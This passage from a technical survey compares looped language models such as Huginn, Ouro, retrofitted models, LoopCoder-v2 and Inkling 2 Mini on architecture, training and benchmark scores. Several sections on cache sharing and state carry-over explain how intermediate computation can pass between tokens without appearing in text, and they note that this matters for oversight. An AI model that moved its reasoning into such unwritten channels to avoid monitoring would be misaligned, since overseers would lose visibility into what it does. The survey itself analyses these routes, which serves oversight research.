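The unlooped model was the same size as Huginn but used far less computation. The closest match in computation is OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after training on 800 billion tokens, as many as Huginn. It scores 59.5% on MMLU, against Huginn's 31.4%, and leads on ARC-Easy by ten points. Huginn is ahead on the harder maths set MATH, with 12.6% against 5.7%, and on the coding test HumanEval, with 23.2% against 17.7%. The two models trained on different text, so their designs can't explain all of these differences. Still, the pattern matches what Saunshi and colleagues found in smaller models. OLMo has nine times as many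 weights, which help most with knowledge, and Huginn's loop can make up for having fewer in maths and code.

Geiping and colleagues call Huginn a proof of concept. They did not train an ordinary model on the same data with the same amount of computation, or compare 32 passes through the repeated block with an equal amount of written reasoning.

### Stopping early and sharing the cache

Huginn can stop early without being trained to. After each pass, the software compares the predicted probabilities for the next token with those from the pass before, and stops when they hardly differ. On a test of conversation, stopping early lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56 out of 10. On exam questions, the model needed an average of 3.5 more passes for moral scenarios than for high school maths. Yu, So and Park (2026) tried a similar rule in *LoopCD*, stopping when the vectors hardly change between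 passes. This roughly doubled Huginn's speed, from 5.1 to 10.1 tokens a second, without lowering its maths scores.

The same flexibility lets Huginn draft several tokens with a few passes each and then check them with more passes, reusing the vectors from the draft. Inkling 2 Mini needs a separate network to draft tokens.

Geiping and colleagues also reduced the key-value cache by storing keys and values for only 16 passes per token, with the 17th pass overwriting the first, the 18th the second, and so on. Scores on maths and conversation didn't fall. This is a form of the cache sharing described earlier and has the same side effect. When the model starts a new token, the first pass reads keys and values that the 17th pass computed for earlier tokens. Results can therefore move down by 16 passes, or 64 layer applications, from one token to the next without going through the text.

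In another experiment, the team started each token from the previous token's final vector instead of from noise, and the model then needed fewer passes on some tasks. This lets the model carry intermediate results directly from one token to the next without writing them out. A looped model can't do this if it starts every token afresh and keeps a separate cache for each pass, so how a loop starts and stores its results is as relevant to oversight as the number of passes.

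### Huginn and Inkling 2 Mini side by side

Both models loop half of their stored layers, but the loop accounts for a larger share of layer applications in Huginn. When Huginn runs 32 passes, that share is 97%, compared with 75% in the Mini.

| | Huginn | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prelude, core and coda | 2, 4 and 2 layers | 6, 12 and 6 layers |
| Share of layers looped | Half | Half |
| Passes | Any number, usually 32 | 3 |
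| Layer applications per token | 132 at 32 passes | 48 |
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 26.4 billion |
| Mixture of experts | No | Yes, 8 of 128 experts per token |
| Start of the loop | Random noise | Presumably the prelude's output; unconfirmed |
| Input fed in at every pass | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Passes during training | Random | Unconfirmed; up to 5 in the variable-loop model |
| Gradient | Through the last 8 passes | Unconfirmed |
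| Training tokens | 800 billion | 1 trillion after pruning; earlier total unconfirmed |

The figures for the Mini's experts and its training after pruning come from TrustList and Constantin. The Mini has little need for truncated backpropagation, because storing the vectors of three passes takes much less memory than storing those of 32. Because its number of passes is fixed, it can't use more passes on a hard token.

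Mixture of experts probably makes the larger practical difference. Geiping and colleagues say that Huginn, at its deepest settings, uses about as much computation as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. Under Thinking Machines' assumptions for a laptop, it would then generate about six tokens a second, compared with 57 for the Mini. Huginn runs all of its core weights on every pass, while the Mini uses a small fraction of its own, so the Mini can store over seven times as many weights and still need only about a ninth of the computation per token.

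## Ouro and converted models: two other ways to train a looped language model

Huginn ran its core about 32 times per token in training, so most of its computation went into repeated passes. Two approaches from late 2025 used far fewer passes. Ouro, a pair of small models from ByteDance's Seed team and several universities, was trained first with eight passes and then with four, on almost ten times as much text as Huginn. Other groups took models already trained without loops, repeated some of their layers and trained them a little further.

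### Ouro's loop and exit gate

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented Ouro models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. The models have no prelude or coda. The whole stack, 24 layers in the smaller model and 48 in the larger, runs four times between the embedding table and the output matrix. Each token goes through 96 or 192 layers, compared with 48 in Inkling 2 Mini.

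The output matrix can produce a prediction after any pass. After each pass, a small trained component called the exit gate estimates the probability that the token should stop there. As in the Universal Transformer's learned halting, each estimate applies only if the token hasn't already stopped, and the last pass gets the remaining probability. If the estimates after the first three passes are 20%, 50% and 50%, the chances of stopping at each of the four passes are 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%. The user sets a threshold, which can be changed without retraining, and the software stops at the first pass where the running total of these chances reaches it. In this example, a threshold of 50% gives two passes and a threshold of 70% gives three.

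During pretraining, the model and the gate learn together from one loss. For a single token it is

loss = Σ_t p(t) × ℓ(t) − β × H(p)

H(p) = −Σ_t p(t) × log p(t)

where p(t) is the chance of stopping at pass t and ℓ(t) is the prediction error after that pass. H is the entropy of the gate's choice, which is highest when all the passes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Without this term, the gate would end up choosing the last pass every time. Later passes usually predict a little better, so training shifts probability towards them. They then count for more in the loss, improve further and attract still more probability.

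The constant β sets how strongly the entropy term resists this. For given prediction errors, the loss is lowest when

p(t) ∝ exp(−ℓ(t) / β)

The team first used β = 0.1, then 0.05. At 0.05, a pass should get about 2.7 times the probability of another pass whose error is 0.05 higher, so small improvements shift the gate's probabilities without putting all the probability on one depth.

Zhu and colleagues then froze the language model and trained the gate alone. Its target probability of continuing depends on how much the latest pass reduced the error:

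target = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (improvement − 0.005)))

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 99%, while no improvement gives 44%, so the gate gets a much clearer signal to continue than to stop. It still saves computation. With the gate, the model scored about 66% on MMLU exam questions using an average of 2.5 passes, compared with about 67% using all four. A simple rule that stops when the vector hardly changes between passes scored within one or two points of the gate, so most of the saving doesn't depend on a learned gate.

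### Ouro's training and scores

The team used eight passes for the first three trillion training tokens, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. They cut the passes to four and made two versions of the model, one with the original 24 layers and one with each layer duplicated to make 48. Each version then trained on another 4.7 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.7 trillion.

The table compares the resulting base models with ordinary Qwen3 models, which have about three times as many parameters. All scores are percentages.

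| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

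Zhu and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency, but the gain is only in storage. With four passes, the Ouro models use about 5.6 and 10.4 billion weights per token, counting repeated uses, compared with 4 and 8 billion for the Qwen models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that Ouro 2.6B can be fairly compared only with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters trained with the same compute.

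Ouro had no advantage in training compute in the comparison above, because the Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token on each pass, Ouro 1.4B took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations and Qwen3-4B about 8.6 × 10²³. The training text is a bigger problem for the comparison, because Ouro's later stages were rich in maths, code and worked answers, which may explain much of its lead of more than 20 points on MATH500. Comparing finished models from different developers can't separate the effect of the loop from that of the text.

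On MMLU, Ouro 1.4B scores 41% with one pass, 60% with two, and 67% with three or four. With eight passes, twice as many as in its later training, it drops to 64%. The version of Ouro 2.6B trained for long reasoning falls much further on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 76% at four passes to 39% at eight. Thinking Machines' variable-loop model, by contrast, improved on serial reasoning when run for twice the largest number of passes used in its training.

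Harmful answers became less common with more passes, even beyond four. Some of that decline could reflect lost ability, since the benchmark scores fell too.

### Stored knowledge and its use

Zhu and colleagues tested whether looping lets a model store more facts by training small models on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer, and the sets covered 20,000 to 500,000 people. Models of 1 to 40 million parameters stored about two bits per parameter, with or without a loop. At that rate, the Mini's 26.4 billion parameters would hold about 53 billion bits of facts, a third of its 160-billion-bit file, although a mixture-of-experts model may store facts at a different rate.

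A second experiment used a task that requires very little knowledge but many steps. The models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and give the remainder after division by 23, without writing out the steps. For example, (5 × 7) + 3 is 38, which leaves 15. The columns show percent accuracy at three levels of difficulty, set by the number of operations in the expression.

| Layers × passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
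|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |

Each of the last four models applies 12 layers, counting repeats. An ordinary 12-layer model could match the 3 × 4 model exactly by storing four copies of its three layers, so the gap on the hardest problems must come from differences in the weights the models learn. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights helps because training then has fewer possible solutions to search. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn questions that link three facts.

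### One cache for four passes

Ouro's passes can share a key-value cache when generating tokens, but each pass needs its own when processing the prompt. Sharing the cache during prompt processing lowers the GSM8K score by more than 10 points. During generation, keeping only the last pass's cache barely changes the GSM8K score (78.85% instead of 78.92%) and lowers the MATH-500 score by two points. Keeping only the first pass's cache lowers the GSM8K score to 18.7%.

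Like Huginn's cache sharing, keeping only the last pass's cache has the side effect of letting results move down the stack without passing through text. In the 24-layer model, they can move down by 72 layer applications per token. The exit gate limits the number of passes per token, but with this cache it doesn't limit the length of an unwritten calculation that runs over many tokens.

### Converting a finished model

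Pretraining a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, and an existing model already has useful layers to loop. All layers add to the same running vector, so a layer can make some use of that vector even after later layers have added to it. Further training then adapts the layer to the loop.

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three models of about a billion parameters each into looped models: TinyLlama, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2. They kept the first four of TinyLlama's 22 layers as the prelude and the last four as the coda, looped the eight before the coda and dropped the other six. The converted model has about 73% of the original's parameters, not counting the embedding table and output matrix. Like Huginn, it starts its loop from noise, feeds the prelude's output into every pass and was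 trained with random numbers of passes.

To save compute, the team raised the average number of passes gradually:

average passes = target × (1 − √(1 − s))

where s goes from 0 to 1 over the first 75% of training and the software rounds the result up. With a target of 32, the average is only 10 when s is one half. Over the whole of training, this schedule needs about half as many passes as training at the target from the start.

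The main test used 50 billion tokens of maths text. The original TinyLlama scored 1.6% on GSM8K. After training on this text, the ordinary version scored 26.6% and the looped version, with a target of 32 passes, scored 45.0%, so the text accounts for 25 points of the gain and looping for another 18. The looped version used more compute on the same tokens, but it also did better at equal training compute, except at small budgets, where the two were about level.

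Training on maths alone made both versions worse at general language tasks. The team therefore tried a healing stage of 26 billion tokens of educational web text, followed by 26 billion tokens of mixed, higher-quality text. Healing raised the looped model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 32.7% to 37.7%. The ordinary model, which had no missing layers to make up for, gained only 1.3 points. Under this recipe, looping with a target of four passes added 6 points on GSM8K, compared with 11 after training on maths alone. Better text may provide some of the same benefit as looping.

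*Encode, Think, Decode* (Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda, 2025) kept all 16 layers of OLMo 2 1B and repeated four in the middle. It reran the last stage of the model's original training with the loop in place, which took 50 billion tokens, or 1.25% of the number in pretraining. It added no parameters or new data, and it trained a separate model for each number of passes through the loop. Scores are in percent.

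| Passes | Layer applications | Factual knowledge | Reading comprehension | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 37.6 | 52.2 | 44.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 38.1 | 56.1 | 51.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 37.6 | 56.1 | 54.4 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 28 | 37.7 | 57.8 | 55.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 4.3 |

The paper highlights relative gains of 28% on GSM8K and 36% on MATH. These amount to 12.5 points on GSM8K but only 1.7 on MATH, where the score falls below the baseline with four or five passes. Factual knowledge hardly changes, as in the variable-loop model.

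Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, converted the same model with the same split of layers, but varied the number of passes during training. Their results help with the earlier problem that a looped model's one-pass score may understate what an ordinary model would do. On GSM8K, an ordinary version trained on the same data scored 44.1%. A looped model trained with an average of four passes scored 40.9% with one pass and 56.2% with four. Another, trained with an average of eight, scored 22.6% with one pass and 56.3% with eight. Using the one-pass score as the baseline would overstate the gain from looping by about a quarter for the first looped model and make it look nearly three times as large for the second. The variable-loop model trained with at most five passes, so its error is probably closer to the smaller one, though DeepSWE is a very different test.

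### Which layers to repeat

Koishekenov and colleagues chose their four layers by measuring how far each layer turns the running vector. In OLMo 2, the early layers turn it sharply. The turning slows around the seventh layer, stays steady for the next four and increases again over the last five. They propose that the early layers interpret the text and retrieve knowledge, the middle ones do most of the reasoning, and the last ones prepare the output. Earlier pruning research by Gromov and colleagues supports part of this. They found that removing layers that turn the vector only a little hardly affected factual recall but harmed reasoning.

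McLeish and colleagues compared several selections of layers from Llama 3.2 by training loss. The best selection used early layers for the prelude and later ones for the core and coda.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly*, tested which layers to loop in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer speech model. Looping layers 3 to 5 made its transcription less accurate. Looping layers 9 to 11 scored 6.3 points higher than looping layers 15 to 17 on understanding a speaker's tone of voice and 3.6 points higher on reasoning about it, while looping the later layers improved the style of the replies. Information about tone fades before the middle layers, which is a reason to loop fairly early that is specific to speech. The experiment is therefore better evidence against looping the first few layers than for any exact position.

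The table counts layers from one, so the Mini's core is layers 7 to 18.

| Model | Repeated layers | Position in the original stack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (Cai and colleagues) | 9–11 of 28 | 29–39% |
| OLMo 2 1B (Koishekenov and colleagues) | 8–11 of 16 | 44–69% |
| TinyLlama (McLeish and colleagues) | 11–18 of 22 | 45–82% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 7–18 of 24 | 25–75% |
| Ouro | All | 0–100% |

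Ouro shows that a model can repeat its first and last layers if it is trained that way from the start. In a model already trained without looping, the first layers have learned to work on vectors straight from the embedding table, and the vectors that come out of the last layer are quite different. The case for repeating only the middle layers is therefore strongest for converted models.

The order of the repeats matters too. Gao and colleagues ran each layer of a six-billion-parameter model twice before moving on to the next, instead of repeating the whole stack. This did slightly worse at first but better after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. In that order, early layers finish before later ones run, so the model can't combine facts in the way described earlier for Oslo and Norwegian. Some of the benefit of looping may therefore come from more computation in each layer. The late reversal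 is also a reason for caution about conversion experiments, which stop after about 50 billion tokens.

### Fine-tuning a looped model

A loop can make later training harder. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro without success. Fast text-generation software is designed for every token to take the same path, which made it hard to use with a variable number of passes. Training with a fixed four passes ran normally but didn't improve the scores, perhaps because the small models had little left to gain.

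In *Loop Dropout*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found another problem when they fine-tuned Ouro with LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction reduced the error by 32% when applied only on the fourth pass, but by 12% when applied only on the first. To fix this, they randomly turned the correction off for half the passes during training and doubled it for the rest, which raised Ouro 1.4B's score on MATH-500 from 38.9% to 47.5%. Anyone fine-tuning the Mini could check for the same imbalance between passes.

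Chen and colleagues improved their converted model further by training its four core layers on answers the model had written using four passes. Training through a single pass raised its four-pass GSM8K score from 56.2% to 62.7%, while training through all four raised it only to 56.9%. Single-pass training lost this advantage in a model without input injection, so the method may not carry over to the Mini.

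### How Inkling 2 Mini differs

Thinking Machines fixed the Mini's number of passes at three, so the model can't save computation with an exit gate as Ouro does. But every token takes the same path, which makes reinforcement learning and fast text generation simpler.

Ouro started from untrained weights, and the converted models started as finished models without loops. The Mini started instead from a model with about three times as many experts, which the lab pruned and then healed on one trillion tokens. McLeish and colleagues also had to heal their models after pruning, but they had removed whole layers.

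It is not known whether the Mini already looped before it was pruned. The conversion experiments show that a lab can add a loop late, at least in small models, and the Mini's healing used 20 times as many tokens as those experiments did. A late loop is also one possible explanation, given earlier, for the small difference in training cost, if the Mini looped on about 14% of its training tokens. If those tokens were the trillion used for healing, the Mini's training would total about seven trillion tokens, close to Ouro's 7.7 trillion, but this is only a guess.

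The order of pruning and looping affects which earlier models are the best guide to the Mini. If the loop came after pruning, the Mini is a converted model on a much larger scale, and the healing stage had to make up for the missing experts while also training the middle layers to repeat. If the loop came first, the Mini is closer to Huginn, and the placement evidence from converted models does less to explain why the lab kept the outer layers out of the loop.

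## Is an extra pass worth an extra layer? Scaling experiments of 2026

Gao and colleagues argued that the fair comparison for Ouro is an ordinary model with four times as many weights. The same problem of choosing a comparison arises with every looped model, which can reasonably be compared with an ordinary model that stores the same number of weights, sends each token through the same number of layers, or takes the same amount of computation to train. A looped model can perform better in one of these comparisons and worse in the other two.

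*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) describes a looped model with 410 million parameters in eight layers. The first two and last two layers run once and the middle four run four times, so each token goes through 20 layer applications. The model predicts text about as well as an unlooped model with 580 million parameters trained on the same text, but training it takes as much compute as training an unlooped model with one billion.

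| What is equal | Unlooped opponent | Which predicts text better |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 410 million parameters, same text | Looped model |
| Layer applications | 1 billion parameters in 20 distinct layers, same text | Unlooped model |
| Training compute | 580 million parameters, 1.7 times as much text | Unlooped model |

In the last row, the smaller unlooped model would already tie on the same text, and its lower cost per token pays for more.

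The right comparison depends on which resource is scarce. Looping reduces the memory needed for weights, which is useful on a laptop but much less so in a data centre. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated how many 4,000-token texts an 80GB accelerator could process at once with their largest models. An unlooped model with 20 layers could handle 105. A looped version with eight passes and the same 20 layer applications needs 0.98GB for its weights instead of 2.55GB, but it could handle only 108 texts because the key-value caches take up most of the memory. A looped model that kept all the unlooped model's weights and ran its core eight times could handle only 16.

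### What a pass is worth

To measure the value of a pass, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models with 20 layer applications each. The looped models made two, four or eight passes through a core of eight, four or two layers. The unlooped models had 35 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and the looped models of the same width had between 31% and 61% as many. The team then fitted one formula to all the results:

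L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

Here L is the loss on new text, N_once the number of weights in the prelude and coda, N_rec the number in the core, r the number of passes and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, with E = 1.57, α = 0.20 and β = 0.37. The exponent φ measures the value of repetition. At φ = 1, repeating a layer would be as good as adding a distinct one, and at φ = 0, extra passes would add nothing.

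The best fit was φ = 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.53). The table shows what this means for a looped core.

| Passes | Compute in the core | Distinct cores it is worth | Added by the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 1.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3× | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 4× | 1.89 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 8× | 2.60 | 0.16 |

At equal training compute, the best looped models had a higher loss than the best unlooped ones, by 0.03 to 0.06 with two passes, 0.05 to 0.08 with four and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. A loss 0.06 higher means about 6% higher perplexity. In a check with about 20 times the largest compute budget, the gap at four passes was still 0.061.

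φ depends on how the model is built and trained. In a smaller set of runs, truncated backpropagation, which Huginn's developers used to save memory, lowered φ from 0.45 to 0.38. Each pass contributed less, but the models still reached a lower loss because the saved compute allowed training on about 30% more text. Hyper-connections, which carry several parallel copies of the running vector from pass to pass, raised φ to 0.65.

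The main weakness of this result is that it is about predicting ordinary text, while developers mostly use loops to improve reasoning. When the team fitted the formula to specific tasks, φ was 0.58 for factual questions and 0.71 for reading comprehension. Results on maths problems and simple reasoning exercises varied too much between runs to give a value.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with training text held equal. Its looped model beat an unlooped one of the same size on all 12 benchmarks. But a 3.9-billion-parameter model with the same compute per token at run time matched or beat the looped one, and cost less to train. The difference was only about a point on maths and reading comprehension.

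### Why loops become unstable

Looped models can also fail during training. The running vector sometimes grows until the loss jumps or the run collapses. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced this to the step that combines the vector with the prelude's output before each pass. Without the attention and feed-forward parts, the loop is

h_(t+1) = A × h_t + B × e

where h is the running vector, e is the prelude's output, and A and B are matrices. If A multiplies some part of the vector by 1.2 on every pass, that part grows 18-fold in 16 passes. If the factor is 0.8, the old value fades to 3% and the fresh input keeps the vector at a moderate size.

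Some models simply add e to the vector, which corresponds to a factor of exactly 1, the borderline case. Huginn learns the matrix instead, and nothing keeps its factors below 1. In the team's runs with a learned matrix, training converged when the largest factor stayed below 1 and diverged otherwise.

Parcae, the team's model, replaces the matrix with a separate factor for each number in the vector:

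a = exp(−Δ × exp(w))

For any w and any positive Δ that training produces, a stays between 0 and 1. The team also normalized the prelude's output and drew a separate number of passes for each text in a batch, which reduced sudden jumps in the loss. They tested five learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The original looped design converged only at the lowest, a version with Huginn's extra normalization at the lowest two, and Parcae at all five.

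If each pass multiplies a vector's length by 1.2, three passes lengthen it by only 73%, so Inkling 2 Mini should need less of this kind of protection against such growth than a model that makes 16 or 32 passes.

### More passes or more text

Prairie and colleagues then asked how to spend a training budget when the number of weights is fixed, which is roughly the situation of a lab that wants its model to fit on a laptop. More compute can pay for more passes or for more text. In models of 140 and 370 million parameters, the best choice was to increase both:

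best average number of passes ∝ C^0.40

best number of training tokens ∝ C^0.78

where C is the training compute. Doubling the compute therefore calls for about 1.3 times as many passes and 1.7 times as much text.

Looping improved results only at the larger training budgets. At the smallest budget for each size, the unlooped model scored higher on Core, which combines several benchmarks. At the largest, the looped model led by 1.2 points with 140 million parameters and by 2.0 with 370 million. A model of fixed size gains less and less from further text, and at some point extra passes become a better use of the budget. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training, which rises with every pass.

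When the amount of training text was also held equal, a 770-million-parameter Parcae model using eight passes scored 25.07 on Core, close to the 25.45 scored by an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Running more passes than in training hardly helped. The loss followed

L(T) = L∞ + Z × exp(−z × T / μ)

where T is the number of passes at run time, μ is the average number in training, and L∞, Z and z are constants. Gains had nearly stopped by T = μ. The variable-loop model kept improving on serial reasoning at twice its trained maximum, but the two results are compatible. Loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on a long chain of steps.

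How the loop receives its input may also matter. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compared eight models from four families. The models that receive the input again at every pass improved or levelled off with more passes. Models that only carry the running vector forward predicted text best within their trained depth, and their reasoning-tuned versions got worse with each further pass. The variable-loop model behaved more like the first group on serial reasoning, which weakly suggests that its core receives the prelude's output at every pass.

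### A middle block that runs three times

The published design closest to the Mini's is in *Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026). It puts about a quarter of the weights in the prelude, half in the core and a quarter in the coda, and runs the core three times. The Mini divides its 24 layers in the same proportions.

The team trained a plain loop and the Hyperloop, a loop with hyper-connections. After the prelude, the Hyperloop makes four copies of the running vector. Before each pass, it mixes them into one vector for the core. After the pass, it adds a different amount of the result to each copy, along with a learned signal that identifies the pass. The mixing weights depend on the token and differ between passes, so the passes can differ slightly despite sharing the core's weights. These changes add only 150,000 to 300,000 parameters.

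The table gives the perplexity of models with equal layer applications and equal training text. Lower is better.

| Stored parameters, unlooped and looped | Unlooped | Plain loop | Hyperloop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 238 million and 136 million | 14.65 | 14.85 | 14.40 |
| 991 million and 579 million | 10.19 | 10.02 | 9.65 |
| 2,018 million and 991 million | 8.60 | 8.68 | 8.49 |

The plain loop also beat the unlooped model on average benchmark accuracy at all three sizes, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. This is better than the formula with φ = 0.46 would predict. Schwethelm and colleagues measured a loss gap of at least 0.03 even with two passes, whereas here the plain loop is within 0.02 of the unlooped model and once beats it. The two teams used different optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, but neither paper shows whether that explains the difference.

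More training text weakened the case for the loop. When Zeitoun and colleagues trained their smallest models on 100 billion tokens instead of 12.5 billion, the plain loop's deficit against the unlooped model grew from 0.20 to 0.41. The Hyperloop went from 0.25 ahead of the unlooped model to 0.04 behind. Larger budgets favoured looping in Parcae's experiments, but those compared looped and unlooped models with the same number of weights. Here the unlooped model has nearly twice as many, and a long training run gives it time to use the extra weights.

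Both results are relevant to the Mini, which trained on at least a trillion tokens, about 300 for each active parameter. The small models in the longer test trained on 400 or more per parameter. If the lab had a fixed memory limit, a long run was a good reason to loop layers. But it would probably have left the Mini further behind a model with 48 distinct layers than a shorter run would.

The team also converted the finished models to four-bit weights. At the largest size, perplexity rose by 0.29 for the plain loop, 0.11 for the unlooped model and 0.10 for the Hyperloop. Rounding the weights after training seems to degrade a plain loop more than the other two designs, which is consistent with the earlier argument about repeated errors.

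Another test kept the total at 16 layer applications but varied the number of layers in the core and the number of passes. The plain loop reached a perplexity of 14.85 with four layers run three times, 15.18 with three layers run four times, and 15.76 with two layers run six times. The last configuration uses 19% fewer weights than the first. If memory allows, a longer core with fewer passes is better.

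### Where to loop, and what to feed in

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) converted an Ouro-style model into a Huginn-style one step by step. Every looped version had 730 million parameters in 28 layers, used 112 layer applications per token and was trained on 336 billion tokens. The Ouro-style model ran all 28 layers four times. The other looped versions ran an eight-layer prelude once, a 12-layer core eight times and an eight-layer coda once.

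The table places three looped versions between two unlooped models, one with equal weights and one with equal layer applications. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | 28 layers, unlooped | All 28 looped | Middle 12 looped | Middle 12 looped, with injection | 112 layers, unlooped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 29.2 | 47.6 |
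| BBH (varied reasoning) | 34.4 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39.9 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 38.8 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 21.3 | 29.9 | 28.7 | 34.2 | 42.1 |

Every looped version beats the unlooped model with the same number of weights and loses to the one with four times as many. The middle loop closes 94% of the gap between those two models on GSM8K, but only 25% on TriviaQA. An extra pass helps much more on some tasks than on others, which a single exponent fitted to the loss can't show.

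Looping only the middle helped most on maths, which fits Koishekenov and colleagues' idea that the middle layers do most of the reasoning.

Input injection improved the scores on coding, exam questions and BBH, where the model has to keep checking the prompt, but lowered both maths scores. Repeatedly adding the original input may move the vector away from a partial result, though the experiment didn't test this. Each design had only one training run, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

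It is not known whether the Mini uses injection. In Schwethelm and colleagues' setup, a four-pass model without it failed to train, ending with a loss of 7.40 instead of 2.79. But Huang and colleagues' eight-pass middle loop, also trained without injection, had the best maths scores of any looped model in the table. Injection is therefore not a general requirement, and the Mini could work without it.

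Other features of Huginn proved unnecessary. Starting the loop from noise instead of the prelude's output changed six of the ten benchmark scores by more than a point, raising two and lowering four. Splitting the running state into a fast and a slow part also changed six scores by more than a point, raising three and lowering three.

### Loops with mixture of experts

The comparison changes when the feed-forward steps use a mixture of experts. Huang and colleagues trained a Huginn-style model of this kind that stores 8 billion parameters and uses 0.8 billion of them in one run through its layers. Over all its passes, it uses about 3.2 billion parameters per token, counting repeated uses. They compared it with a model that had 112 distinct layers and 32 billion parameters, and trained both on the same 500 billion tokens with the same compute.

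| Benchmark (%) | Looped, 8 billion stored | Unlooped, 32 billion stored |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 | 80.8 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| MATH500 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 49.4 | 56.1 |
| TriviaQA | 51.0 | 59.0 |

The unlooped model led on seven of the ten benchmarks. On the benchmarks available for both comparisons, its average lead was 1.7 points, compared with 5.0 among models without experts. One reason may be that the looped model can pick different experts on each pass. When the team forced passes two to eight to use the experts from the first, accuracy fell on all six tests. By contrast, He and colleagues found that routers tend to repeat their choices, so the benefit probably depends on how the developers train the router. The forced-reuse experiment on Huang and colleagues' model would be easy to repeat on the Mini.

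*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) set a harder test, comparing a looped model with a larger unlooped one at equal training compute. The looped model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 3 trillion tokens, while the unlooped model had 2.9 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. With four or five passes, the looped model matched the larger one on BBH and GSM8K but scored lower overall.

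### LoopCoder-v2 and parallel passes

*LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of an extra pass hurting performance. The team trained four 7-billion-parameter coding models with one to four passes, each on 18 trillion tokens, and tested each model with the same number of passes used in its training.

| Benchmark | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
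| SWE-bench Verified | 43.0 | 64.4 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 14.0 | 31.0 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 27.4 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 38.0 | 46.5 | 36.9 | 34.3 |

The one-pass model here is an unlooped model, not the variable-loop model set to one pass. It has the same number of weights and the same training text as the looped model, so the 21-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is strong evidence that a loop can improve agentic coding when storage is fixed.

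The decline after two passes may come from the way LoopCoder-v2 runs them. In an ordinary loop, a token's second pass can't begin until its first has finished. LoopCoder-v2 removes the wait by starting each later pass from the vector of the token before:

input(i, r) = embedding(i) + h(i − 1, r − 1)

where i is the token's position and r is the pass. In "The capital of Norway is", the second pass for "is" starts from the embedding of "is" and the first-pass vector of "Norway". That vector is ready before the model reaches "is", so the passes can run side by side in almost the time of one. Later passes also reuse the first pass's key-value cache and keep their own keys and values only for a window of 64 tokens.

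Each pass after the first builds on the wrong token's intermediate result. Yang and colleagues measured this mismatch as the distance between neighbouring tokens' vectors and found it nearly constant from pass to pass. They measured the benefit of each pass by how much it changed the predicted probabilities, and found it was largest on the second pass. They conclude that from the third pass on, the steady harm from this mismatch outweighs the shrinking benefit.

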